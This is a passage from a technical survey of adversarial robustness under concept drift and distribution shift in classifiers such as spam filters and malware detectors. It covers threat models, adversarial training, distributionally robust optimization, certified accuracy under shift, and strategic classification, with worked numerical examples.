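# Adversarial robustness under concept drift and distribution shift in deployed predictive models

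## Drift, adversarial attack and how they differ

A predictive model assigns labels to inputs, such as spam or legitimate to an email, fraudulent or genuine to a card payment, and malicious or harmless to a phone app. Engineers fit the model to past examples with known labels, then deploy it on new, unlabelled inputs. This works as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones, but often they stop doing so. Some changes have ordinary causes, such as seasons, changing demand and ageing sensors (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025, *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*). Others are deliberate, because spammers, fraudsters and malware authors profit when the model gets an input wrong and will rework their inputs until it does.

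Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it receives in use. Drift, or concept drift, is distribution shift that unfolds over time in a stream of data. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct labels while an opponent manipulates its inputs or its training data. A spam filter must handle both drift and opponents, and these requirements can conflict because retraining on new mail keeps the filter current but also lets spammers write some of the training data.

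### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

For a spam filter, p(x) describes the mail that arrives, and p(y|x) is the chance that a message with a given content is spam. In the other factoring, p(y)p(x|y), p(y) is the share of spam in all mail, and p(x|y) describes what spam and legitimate mail each look like. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defined the main kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

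Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a firm that predicts customers' behaviour from their social and economic circumstances, and whose customer base changes. The correct rule stays the same, but the model only approximates it, and does so worst where training examples were few. Even a perfect model can lose accuracy. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues with a single numerical input, two clusters of inputs move from −2 and 2 to −1 and 1 while the labelling rule stays the same. More inputs then fall near zero, where the two labels are almost equally likely.

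Prior shift is a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed: spam becomes rarer, but the spam that remains looks as it always did.

Concept shift changes the relation between input and label, so the same input should now get a different label. Webb and colleagues give the example of a tax return that may stop being compliant when tax law changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays fixed, or a change in p(x|y) while p(y) stays fixed. In their scheme, the first definition applies when the input causes the label, and the second when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Webb and colleagues reject this causal distinction because real tasks mix both directions and many learning methods use only correlations.

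The categories of drift can overlap, and authors define them differently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that prior shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged but can change p(y|x). For example, if spam becomes rarer, an ambiguous message is more likely to be legitimate than before. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one published definition of covariate shift that required p(y|x) to stay the same and another that required it to change. Webb and colleagues define a "concept" as the whole joint distribution p(x, y), so they count any change in it over time as concept drift, including covariate shift.

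### Prior shift in a spam filter

An invented example shows how far prior shift alone can move a reported score. A filter catches 90% of spam (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate mail (its false positive rate). Spam then falls from 40% of all mail to 10%, and nothing else changes. Per 1,000 messages:

| | Spam is 40% of mail | Spam is 10% of mail |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught | 360 of 400 | 90 of 100 |
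| Legitimate mail flagged | 12 of 600 | 18 of 900 |
| Precision (share of flagged mail that is spam) | 360 of 372, or 96.8% | 90 of 108, or 83.3% |
| Accuracy (share of all mail labelled correctly) | 94.8% | 97.2% |

Precision drops by more than 13 points and accuracy rises, although the filter has not changed and treats each kind of mail exactly as before. Whether someone would conclude that the filter had decayed or improved depends on which metric they were watching.

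By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 0.90/0.02, or 45. Starting odds of 40 to 60 become 30 to 1, while odds of 10 to 90 become only 5 to 1. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) therefore recommends monitoring recall and specificity (the share of legitimate cases that the model leaves alone), which do not depend on the class mix. Precision, accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, all depend on it, so comparing precision or F1 between two periods with different shares of malicious inputs partly measures the difference in those shares.

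### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

Drift can also be abrupt, slow or recurring. Webb and colleagues illustrate abrupt drift with a stock market crash and slow drift with a recession. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as when weather patterns come back with the seasons or a person's phone app use changes back each time they get home from work.

The term "gradual drift" covers two processes that some authors separate. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reserves "gradual" for a transition in which an old and a new data-generating process coexist, and uses "incremental" for a single process whose parameters change slightly at each step. Webb and colleagues call the first probabilistic drift. Their example is a faulty sensor that alternates with its replacement during testing until only the replacement remains.

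They also quantify drift. Its magnitude is the distance between the distributions at the start and end of a period, and its path length is the total distance covered along the way. A distribution that moves away and returns has zero magnitude over the full cycle but a positive path length. Comparing this January with last January can thus miss drift that occurred in July and later reversed. Anyone using a drift detector, a procedure that raises an alarm when data no longer resemble a reference, therefore has to choose which periods to compare.

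### Evasion, poisoning and the threat model

Attacks on predictive models differ in when they happen. In evasion, an attacker changes an input at prediction time so that the model misclassifies it. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model by inserting data that it will later learn from. A model that never retrains can be poisoned only until its training ends, while one that updates itself from incoming data can be poisoned for as long as it runs.

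Judging an attack or a defence requires a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to force particular errors, to make the system useless to everyone, or to extract private information. Capabilities include controlling some of the training data, controlling inputs at prediction time, and querying the model and reading its answers. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers, and grey-box attackers lie in between. White-box access is often unrealistic, but assuming it lets researchers test a defence against the worst case.

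The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong in the way the attacker wants. This rate depends heavily on the threat model. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker to disguise Android malware from detectors that returned only a label. The attacker practised on a substitute detector and then had twenty queries per sample against the real one. When the substitute used the same type of classifier and input features as the target, 96.6% of the malware got through. Across all 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, many of them badly matched, the figure was 78.8%. Both rates exclude malware that any of the detectors missed before it was disguised.

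Clean performance is a model's performance on inputs that no experimenter has altered with an attack. The term can be misleading in security work, because a "clean" malware sample may already include its author's attempts to disguise it.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs altered by an attack and so learns to resist it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

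min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction for an input gets worse. The vector θ holds the model's parameters, and δ is the attacker's change to the input x. S expresses the threat model as the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, it often contains every change that alters each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. The inner maximization is the attack, a search for the permitted change that increases the loss most. E averages this worst-case loss over examples from the training distribution, and the outer minimization adjusts θ to make that average small. In practice the two steps alternate, with the attack producing altered inputs and the model training on them with their correct labels.

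If the worst-case loss on an input is small, no change in S can fool the model on that input. Nobody can compute this worst-case loss exactly for a large neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by repeatedly moving the input in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the total change back into S after each step. Up to 100,000 random restarts per example reached very similar losses. This is good evidence that attacks of this type find little worse, but it does not rule out a rare and more damaging input. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs.

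The distribution behind the average and the set S in the formula both stay fixed after training. Drift changes the distribution, and an attacker who discovers a new trick makes changes that S does not include. For malware, S is hard to write down because the program must still run and do its damage after the change; McFadden and colleagues let the attacker transplant fragments of code from harmless apps. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which NIST lists among its limitations.

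### Active learning and late labels

The direct remedy for drift is to retrain on recent inputs with their true labels, but labeling costs money. *TESSERACT* (2018), a framework for evaluating malware classifiers over time, cites an estimate that an average company can label about 80 objects a day by hand. Active learning selects for labeling the few new inputs that seem most informative, usually those with the least certain predictions. This suits natural drift, which tends to push inputs into regions where the model's predictions are uncertain. It is less suited to evasion, because a disguised input that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence will seldom reach an analyst.

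Labels also come late. A disputed payment counts as fraud only after the dispute ends, a diagnosis depends on laboratory results, and a borrower defaults months after the loan. Some labels never come. A bank that refuses an applicant does not learn whether that person would have repaid. Prati and de Faria stress that in such cases the model's decisions determine which of its errors are discovered.

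The delay can also differ by class. In card payments, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), fraud is discovered quickly, while most genuine payments are labelled genuine only after a fixed period. The newest labelled data therefore contain too high a share of fraud, which looks like prior shift but is an artefact of timing.

*Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that researchers may wait between ten days and more than two years before using malware scanners' labels, and cites a study in which scanners needed about 19 days to detect most threats. The paper also simulated fixed label delays on Android apps. A one-day delay halved the precision of one updating model that used a drift detector, and models without a detector then did better overall. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*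 (2022) observes that much research on active learning nevertheless assumes that requested labels arrive immediately.

### Adversarial drift

When opponents react to a deployed model, their individual evasions add up to a change in the data stream. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give this adversarial drift three marks:

- Only the malicious class moves. In the notation above, p(x|y) changes for malicious inputs and stays fixed for legitimate ones.
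- The movement depends on the deployed model. Attackers probe the model, learn where it draws its boundary and move to the other side, so a different model would have provoked a different drift.
- The movement aims to defeat that model. A change that leaves the model's performance intact does not count.

Because attacks depend on the model, the defender has some influence over where attackers go next. But an update may not end the attacks, because attackers can probe the updated model too. Sethi and Kantardzic criticize most drift research for treating drift as a benign change that retraining repairs. They are equally critical of security research that tries only to delay the first successful attack and offers no plan for recovery. In the worst case they describe, attackers imitate legitimate inputs so closely that the two classes coincide in every feature the model uses. Retraining on the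 same features is then useless, and the defender has to find new ones.

These marks are hard to verify in real data. Legitimate inputs usually change when malicious ones do. *ActDroid* (2024), a study of Android malware detection, notes that an app's calls to operating system functions can change both because attackers respond to defences and because Android adds and removes functions. Malware authors also improve their software for reasons unrelated to defences, and McFadden and colleagues call drift in malware at least partly "intrinsically intertwined" with evasion. Dependence on the deployed model is even harder to establish, because it is a claim about what attackers would have done against a different model, and historical records cover only the model that was in use.

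The form of a change also does not show its cause. NIST describes phishing pages that got past a commercial detector because their images were cropped, masked or blurred, but images are also altered in these ways for innocent reasons. Webb and colleagues illustrate incremental drift with the introduction of chips in payment cards. This example falls between drift and adversarial attack, because fraudsters changed their methods in response to a defence, but the defence was the card rather than a classifier. A drop in performance over time is therefore evidence of drift, but only weak evidence of who or what caused it.

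### Four measurements

Experimenters can get further than historians here, because they can apply an attack of known strength to data from a known period. Doing so calls for four measurements: performance with and without attack, each before and after drift. Invented figures for the share of spam that a filter catches show why all four are necessary:

| | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
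| Before drift | 90% | 40% |
| After drift | 70% | 35% |

If the attack success rate counts only messages the filter caught in their original form, and missed messages stay missed, the rate falls from 56% (50 of 90) before drift to 50% (35 of 70) after it. By that measure the filter has become more robust, yet the share of attacked spam that reaches the inbox has risen from 60% to 65%. The lower right figure, 35%, also cannot be calculated from the other three. Drift alone lowers the filter's catch rate by 20 points and attack alone lowers it by 50, so adding the two drops would give a catch rate of 20% when both are present, not 35%.

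## Theory: whether training against attacks protects against natural shift

In theory, training a model to withstand attacks only partly protects it against natural drift, even though attackers search for the most harmful change and drift does not. If a model's loss stays below some limit for every distribution near the training data, it also stays below that limit under natural shifts within that range. But training to lower this limit can make the model rely more on spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but do not determine it. If that correlation breaks, the model can do much worse than one that was never trained against attacks.

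### Adversarial training in linear regression

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this conflict in linear regression, where the loss under attack has an exact formula. The label Y is a number rather than a class:

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

The vector of input features, X, follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The vector θ* holds the true weights, ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the weighted sum of the features, and W is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². Only the core features have nonzero true weights. The spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information about Y once the core features are known. Given enough data, ordinary training therefore recovers θ* and gives the spurious features zero weight.

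Now an attacker can add to each input any change δ whose norm ‖δ‖p is at most ε. The expected squared error of a model with weights θ follows in three steps.

1. Without an attack, the model misses by r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩. The attack turns this into r − ⟨δ, θ⟩. By Hölder's inequality, ⟨δ, θ⟩ can be no larger than ε‖θ‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can always reach that size, with whichever sign makes the miss worse, so the worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖θ‖q)².
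2. The average of this over the data is E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖q E|r| + ε²‖θ‖q².
3. The miss r is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ_w². So E[r²] = σ², which is the model's ordinary squared error, and E|r| = c1·σ, where c1 = √(2/π), or about 0.80.

With c2 = 1 − c1², or about 0.36, the terms combine into

loss under attack = c2·σ² + (c1·σ + ε·‖θ‖q)²

Ordinary training minimizes σ alone. Adversarial training also has to keep ‖θ‖q small, and it will accept some extra ordinary error in exchange. The norm ‖·‖q is called the dual of the attack norm, and its form decides what happens to the spurious features:

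| Attack | What the attacker must keep below ε | What the model must keep small |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | The sum of the changes to all features | The largest weight |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | The square root of the sum of squared weights |
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one feature | The sum of the weights, ignoring signs |

### A worked example

Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and ε is 0.5. Consider a model that moves some weight to the spurious feature and uses (0.7, 0.3). Its ordinary squared error is

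0.3² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1² = 0.028

This is nearly three times the 0.010 of the true weights, but the model's weights have an ℓ2 norm of only 0.76, compared with 1 for the true weights. Before regrouping, the three terms of the loss under an ℓ2 attack add up to 0.028 + 0.102 + 0.145 = 0.275 for this model and 0.010 + 0.080 + 0.250 = 0.340 for the true weights.

A model restricted to the core feature has a loss of about 0.322 even at its best weight, about 0.93. The best pair of weights, near (0.69, 0.25), has a loss of about 0.264, so smaller weights do not explain all of the advantage.

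Suppose the correlation between the two features then drops to zero. Y depends on the core feature exactly as before, so p(y|x) has not changed and this is a pure covariate shift.

| Squared error | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.9, no attack | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Correlation 0.9, ℓ2 attack | 0.340 | 0.275 |
| Correlation 0.9, ℓ∞ attack | 0.340 | 0.412 |
| Correlation 0, no attack | 0.010 | 0.190 |
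| Correlation 0, ℓ2 attack | 0.340 | 0.600 |

The shift does not increase the error of the model with the true weights, (1, 0), but it raises the error of the model with weights (0.7, 0.3) almost sevenfold, to 0.19. It also removes the protection against attack that justified the spurious weight. A partial loss of correlation is enough to do this, because (0.7, 0.3) is worse than (1, 0) even under the ℓ2 attack once the correlation falls below about 0.76.

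### Why the attack norm matters

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect as a game. If the model uses only the core feature, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on that feature. A second feature, even a less informative one, forces the attacker to split the budget.

The penalty uses the dual of the attack norm. Under an ℓ2 attack, it depends on the squared weights, so raising the weight on a spurious feature slightly above zero barely increases the penalty, and any correlation makes that small weight worthwhile. Under an ℓ1 attack, the penalty depends only on the largest weight. In the example, weights of (0.5, 0.5) then give a loss of 0.220, compared with 0.340 for the true weights.

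An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, without splitting a budget between them, so a unit of weight adds the same penalty on any feature. In the example, a unit of weight reduces ordinary error more on the core feature, so the trained model puts no weight on the spurious one.

This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If it is multiplied by three, a weight of 0.1 contributes as much to the prediction as 0.3 did before. The weights (0.7, 0.1) have the same ordinary error of 0.028, but they sum to only 0.8, and the loss under the ℓ∞ attack is about 0.295, lower than that of any core-only model. The attacker can still move the spurious feature by 0.5, but that is now small compared with the feature's normal variation. With a correlation of 0.9, a spurious feature starts to receive weight once its scale exceeds that of the core feature by a factor of 1/0.9, or about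 1.11.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, a larger ε shifted more weight to the spurious features. Under ℓ∞ attacks, this happened only after they scaled those features up. They then broke the correlations by adding random noise to the coefficients linking the spurious features to the core ones. This degraded models that used all features more than models restricted to core features, even when the all-feature models had lower error before the shift.

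The theorem assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for an object and its background but not for an object and its colour. It also assumes a linear model and, by using the expected loss, unlimited training data. The same authors also tested twenty adversarially trained image models and mostly found greater reliance on backgrounds, which suggests that the effect extends beyond this setting.

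### When an ℓ∞ attack reduces reliance on spurious features

In the regression model, ordinary training already ignores the spurious features, so adversarial training can only increase the model's reliance on them or leave it unchanged. But in many real tasks, the core feature is noisy. A spurious feature then helps to classify ambiguous inputs, so an ordinarily trained model will use it from the start.

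*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies this case using a task with two equally common classes, a core feature and a spurious feature. Each feature forms two overlapping Gaussian clusters. The core feature's cluster always matches the label, while the spurious feature's cluster matches it in only a share ζ of the training examples. A feature's separability is the squared distance from the midpoint between its clusters to either centre, in units of the clusters' spread. A more separable feature is easier to classify by.

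Because ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse, they replaced it with a two-stage procedure. They fitted a linear classifier to clean data, moved every training input slightly in the direction that hurt this classifier most, and fitted a second classifier to the moved data. They then compared the two classifiers on unaltered test data in which the spurious feature matched the label only half the time.

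When the correlation was moderate, the ℓ∞ perturbation improved accuracy on the shifted test data across a broad range of separabilities. When the correlation was strong, it helped only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious feature; if the spurious feature was more separable, both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could reduce accuracy. The ℓ2 perturbation did not consistently improve accuracy under any condition.

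The geometry of the two attacks explains much of this. An ℓ∞ attacker moves both features by the same amount, so the feature with the smaller weight loses a larger share of its usefulness. An ℓ2 attacker moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so this effect disappears. A second effect works against the core feature under both attacks. Examples whose spurious feature matches the label lie far from the classifier's boundary, and the attack moves them closer, where they influence the fit more.

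Suppose each feature has two clusters, each centred one standard deviation from the midpoint between them. If the spurious correlation holds for 70% of training examples, the best ordinary classifier gives the spurious feature about 21% as much weight as the core feature, and training against a small ℓ∞ perturbation lowers that percentage. If the correlation holds for 95% of examples, the spurious feature gets about 76% as much weight as the core feature. The perturbation then weakens both features almost equally, and training against it raises the percentage.

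These gains come from very small attacks. The budget was 0.01, while the cluster centres lay between 0.5 and 3 standard deviations from the midpoint, so the attacker moved each feature by at most 2% of that distance. The result therefore shows the direction of the effect, but not that the effect is large. Wang and colleagues got matching results when they recomputed the attack at every training step, as standard adversarial training does, but all their experiments used linear classifiers and synthetic data. They also note that separability is hard to measure in real data, so an engineer cannot easily tell in advance whether the favourable conditions hold.

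### Distributionally robust optimization

Both of these results concern one particular shift, the loss of a correlation. Distributionally robust optimization deals with a whole set of shifts at once, by fitting the model to the worst distribution P in a set 𝒫 around the training distribution:

min over θ of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P [ L(θ, x, y) ]

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let 𝒫 be the ball of radius ρ in Wasserstein distance around the training distribution. A function c(x′, x) assigns a value to moving a unit of probability from x to x′, and the distance between two distributions is the smallest average of c over all ways of turning one into the other. The ball includes distributions with inputs that never occurred in training, and real drift often introduces such inputs.

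A direct search over all these distributions would be hopeless, but a duality theorem reduces it to a separate search around each training example. Instead of fixing ρ, one charges the attacker a price γ for each unit of cost. The attacker's best result is then the average, over the original distribution, of

φ(x, y) = max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ·c(x′, x) ]

The attacker moves each input until moving it further would add more penalty than loss. Training alternates between this search and an update of the model, much as in ordinary adversarial training, but with a penalty instead of a hard limit. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is high enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak and is easy to maximize. A high γ corresponds to a small ball, so the method is reliable only for small to moderate shifts. Finding the peak is also NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units,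 a common component whose response has a sharp corner, so Sinha and colleagues used smooth units instead.

They also derived a certificate, an upper limit on the loss that holds for the whole ball. With high probability, for any radius ρ,

worst loss in the ball ≤ γ·ρ + average of φ over the training data + sampling error

The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that for large models it may still be too big for security-critical use. On handwritten digits, their method kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images. It matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against small changes to the images but did worse against large ones.

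Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which moving an input carries no penalty up to a distance ε and an infinite penalty beyond it. The worst case over distributions then equals the average of the worst cases over single inputs. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) credits this result to Staib and Jegelka and to Zhu and colleagues, and *Adversarial flows* (2024) contains another proof. If the penalty instead grows with distance, the attacker is limited only in the average penalty across inputs. If the average distance allowed is 0.1, for example, the attacker can move every input by 0.1, or move a tenth of them by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. This resembles natural drift more closely, since drift rarely changes all inputs equally.

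*Better Safe Than Sorry* applies the equivalence to poisoning. If a poisoner has moved each training input by at most ε, the clean data lie within ε of the poisoned data, so adversarial training on the poisoned data minimizes an upper bound on the loss on clean data. The same argument applies to drift. If next year's data lie within ε of this year's, adversarial training on this year's data minimizes an upper bound on the loss on next year's.

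The regression example is consistent with such a guarantee. After the correlation vanished, the weights (0.7, 0.3) had a squared error of 0.19, still below their loss of 0.275 under the ℓ2 attack. The true weights had a higher loss under attack, 0.340, but an error of only 0.01 after the shift. The model with the lower limit on its worst-case loss can therefore have the higher error on the shift that actually occurs.

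Finite training data add another difficulty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that Wasserstein methods still suffer from robust overfitting, in which resistance to attack on the training examples does not carry over to new ones. They attribute this to statistical error, the gap between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from, and enlarge the set 𝒫 to allow for it. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proved that in an idealized version of adversarial training the best classifier and the best attack both converge as the sample grows. Their proof assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution. More data from last year will therefore bring a model closer to the best defence for last year's distribution, which may not be the best defence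 for next year's.

### Certified accuracy under bounded shift

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, obtained a certificate that works for any classifier, including networks that are not smooth. They add random noise to each input before classifying it. If the Wasserstein distance between the old and the new distribution is at most ε, the accuracy of this noisy classifier changes by at most ψ(ε). The function ψ depends only on the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (here the spread of the noise, not a model's error),

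ψ(ε) = erf( ε / (2√2·σ) )

where erf is the error function. The right-hand side is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls within ε/(2σ) of zero.

The proof pairs each old input with a new one using the optimal transport plan, which minimizes the average distance between paired inputs. Adding noise turns each input into a distribution of possible values. Where the two distributions in a pair overlap, the classifier receives the same values and gives the same answers, so its accuracy on the two inputs can differ by at most the portion that does not overlap. This portion grows with the distance between the inputs, but at a decreasing rate, so its average over all pairs cannot exceed its value at the average distance, and that distance is at most ε.

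With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, a shift of 0.5 by at most 38, and a shift of 1 by at most 68. More noise lowers these limits, but it also makes the inputs harder to classify even without a shift.

A colour cast changes almost every pixel of an image, so it counts as a very large shift when distance is measured between pixels. Kumar and colleagues instead measured colour shifts by how much they scale the red, green and blue channels, and added their noise to those scaling factors. They certified classifiers of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection against changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds and gave limits that hold with 99.9% confidence.

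One variant kept a single colour channel, picked at random. Its certified accuracy was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, because the input no longer contained a balance between colours for the shift to disturb. Protection against shifts of any size is possible when engineers know the form of the shift beforehand and the model can do without the information that the shift corrupts.

The same theorem covers attacks, because an attacker who changes inputs by ε on average moves the distribution by at most ε, even if the attacker leaves some inputs alone and concentrates on the vulnerable ones. A single method can therefore protect against both attack and natural shift, provided both stay within the same ball.

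### How real drift can fall outside the ball

All these guarantees depend on a radius that someone has to choose before the drift occurs. Checking the choice later is also difficult, because the radius limits the distance between distributions of labelled examples, and the labels of recent inputs are often late or missing. Once enough labels have arrived to estimate the distance, an engineer can measure the model's accuracy directly and no longer needs the certificate for that period.

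Small shifts can also add up. Suppose the distribution moves by 0.1 each month, always in the same direction. With Gaussian noise of 0.5, the certificate limits the loss to 8 points after one month but only to 77 after twelve, which makes it nearly useless. Retraining and certifying again on recent data restores the tighter limit, but requires recent labels.

These guarantees restrict the form of the shift at least as much as its size. The classification versions treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, so, as Kim and Kwon note, the attacker may not change the share of each class. Any prior shift, even a fall in spam from 40% of mail to 39%, therefore puts the new distribution infinitely far from the old one.

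Kumar and colleagues describe the shifts they allow as covariate shift, but the term does not quite fit their definition. Each input keeps its label as it moves, so p(y) stays fixed while p(x|y) changes. This permits some concept shift. If spammers adopt the wording of genuine newsletters, that wording becomes more likely to indicate spam, so p(y|x) changes even though no message changes its label. The definition also excludes many ordinary covariate shifts. If a firm gains customers from a group more likely to buy its product, the share of buyers will usually rise, and any such rise puts the new distribution outside every ball of finite radius.

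A new labelling rule, such as a change in tax law, alters the share of non-compliant returns, so the guarantees no longer apply. A larger ball could not help much, because no fixed model that uses only the return can be right both before and after the change.

Even when the labels pose no problem, the chosen distance may be a poor measure of the change. Kumar and colleagues note that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complex shifts, and they leave weather patterns, user preferences and facial expressions to future work. The problem is worse for malware, because a rewritten program can have very different features and still do the same damage. Under adversarial drift, the distribution to guard against also depends on the model that the defender deploys.

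## Theory: when the data respond to the deployed model

When opponents react to the deployed model, a defender can either predict the reaction and deploy a model that will perform well after it, or retrain after each reaction, hoping that the changes get smaller. Both approaches work in theory if opponents react in fairly regular ways.

### A spam filter that anticipates disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail and flags a message if the total score exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer can only add words. Each added word costs 1 unit and each spam message that gets through earns 20, so the spammer looks for the smallest set of innocent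 words that brings the total below the threshold. If adding them would cost more than the message would earn, the spammer sends it unchanged.

A defender who knows all this can work out which disguise each spam message will wear. The probability of receiving a message x′, given that it is spam, becomes

P(x′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would send as x′

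The new filter uses this probability in place of the old one. Dalvi and colleagues tested it on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with wrongly flagged mail counting ten times as heavily as missed spam:

| | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate mail flagged, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, words added | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, words added | 93 | 0 |

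The filter that anticipated the attack thus did as well as the ordinary filter had done without an attack. Anticipation helped less when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. In that case the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the anticipating one missed 164.

The new filter raises fewer false alarms because it treats a message as legitimate if the old filter would catch it and a spammer could easily have disguised it. A spammer is assumed always to use such a disguise, so the formula implies that one who skipped it would get through. The filter is optimal only under the assumptions Dalvi and colleagues made, which are that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer expects an ordinary filter.

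They also let the game continue for many rounds, with the spammer learning a new naive Bayes model of the filter each time. The game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. Innocent words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the next filter scored them as suspicious. The spammer then dropped them, and they looked innocent again.

### Strategic classification

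*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the opponents as ordinary people who want a favourable decision. Its example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents start buying books nobody reads. The school publishes its classifier, applicants change their features if admission is worth the cost, and the school tries to classify them correctly by their original features. Unlike the spammer and the filter, both sides can benefit, since admitting a good pupil helps both the pupil and the school.

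Suppose a school wants to admit everyone with a true score of at least 50, and applicants can inflate their scores by at most 10 points. A cutoff of 50 would let in people with true scores from 40 to 49. A cutoff of 60 admits exactly the right people, because someone with a true score of 50 can reach 60 and someone with 49 can reach only 59. But qualified applicants with true scores below 60 now have to inflate their scores to get in, and those who don't are rejected.

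Choosing the correct cutoff also requires knowing the limit. If applicants can add only 5 points, a cutoff of 60 rejects those with true scores from 50 to 54. If they can add 15, it admits those with true scores from 45 to 49. If the limit differs from person to person, there may be no single cutoff that is right for everyone.

Hardt and colleagues generalized this solution to many features. When the cost of a change depends only on how expensive the old and new features are to have, the school can rank applicants by the cost of their features and choose the best cutoff, allowing for what applicants will pay to reach it. An efficient algorithm finds a nearly optimal cutoff from labelled examples. For general costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard.

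They tested the method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and simulated spammers who responded optimally to the classifier. Although they deliberately gave the algorithm a wrong cost function, it beat a standard linear classifier even when the spammers changed their reviews only a little. This is encouraging for designers who know spammers' costs only roughly, but the simulated spammers' cost function was still similar to the assumed one.

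### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops the explicit opponent and defines D(θ) as the distribution of inputs and labels that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. This covers strategic applicants and fraudsters, but also a bank that charges a higher interest rate when it predicts default, which makes default more likely.

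A model is stable if, once it is deployed, no other model would have lower loss on the resulting data. Retraining on those data therefore returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss of any model when each is evaluated on the data that result from its own deployment.

The school's cutoff illustrates the difference. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have each whole-number true score, applicants inflate their scores only as far as necessary, and the school later learns who was qualified. The school starts with a cutoff of 50. Applicants with true scores from 40 to 49 all report 50, so unqualified applicants outnumber qualified ones ten to one at that score, and retraining moves the cutoff to 51. Applicants adjust their scores to each new cutoff, and retraining gradually raises it to 55. Of the eleven true scores now reported as 55, six are qualified and five are not,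 so raising the cutoff again would add more errors than it removed.

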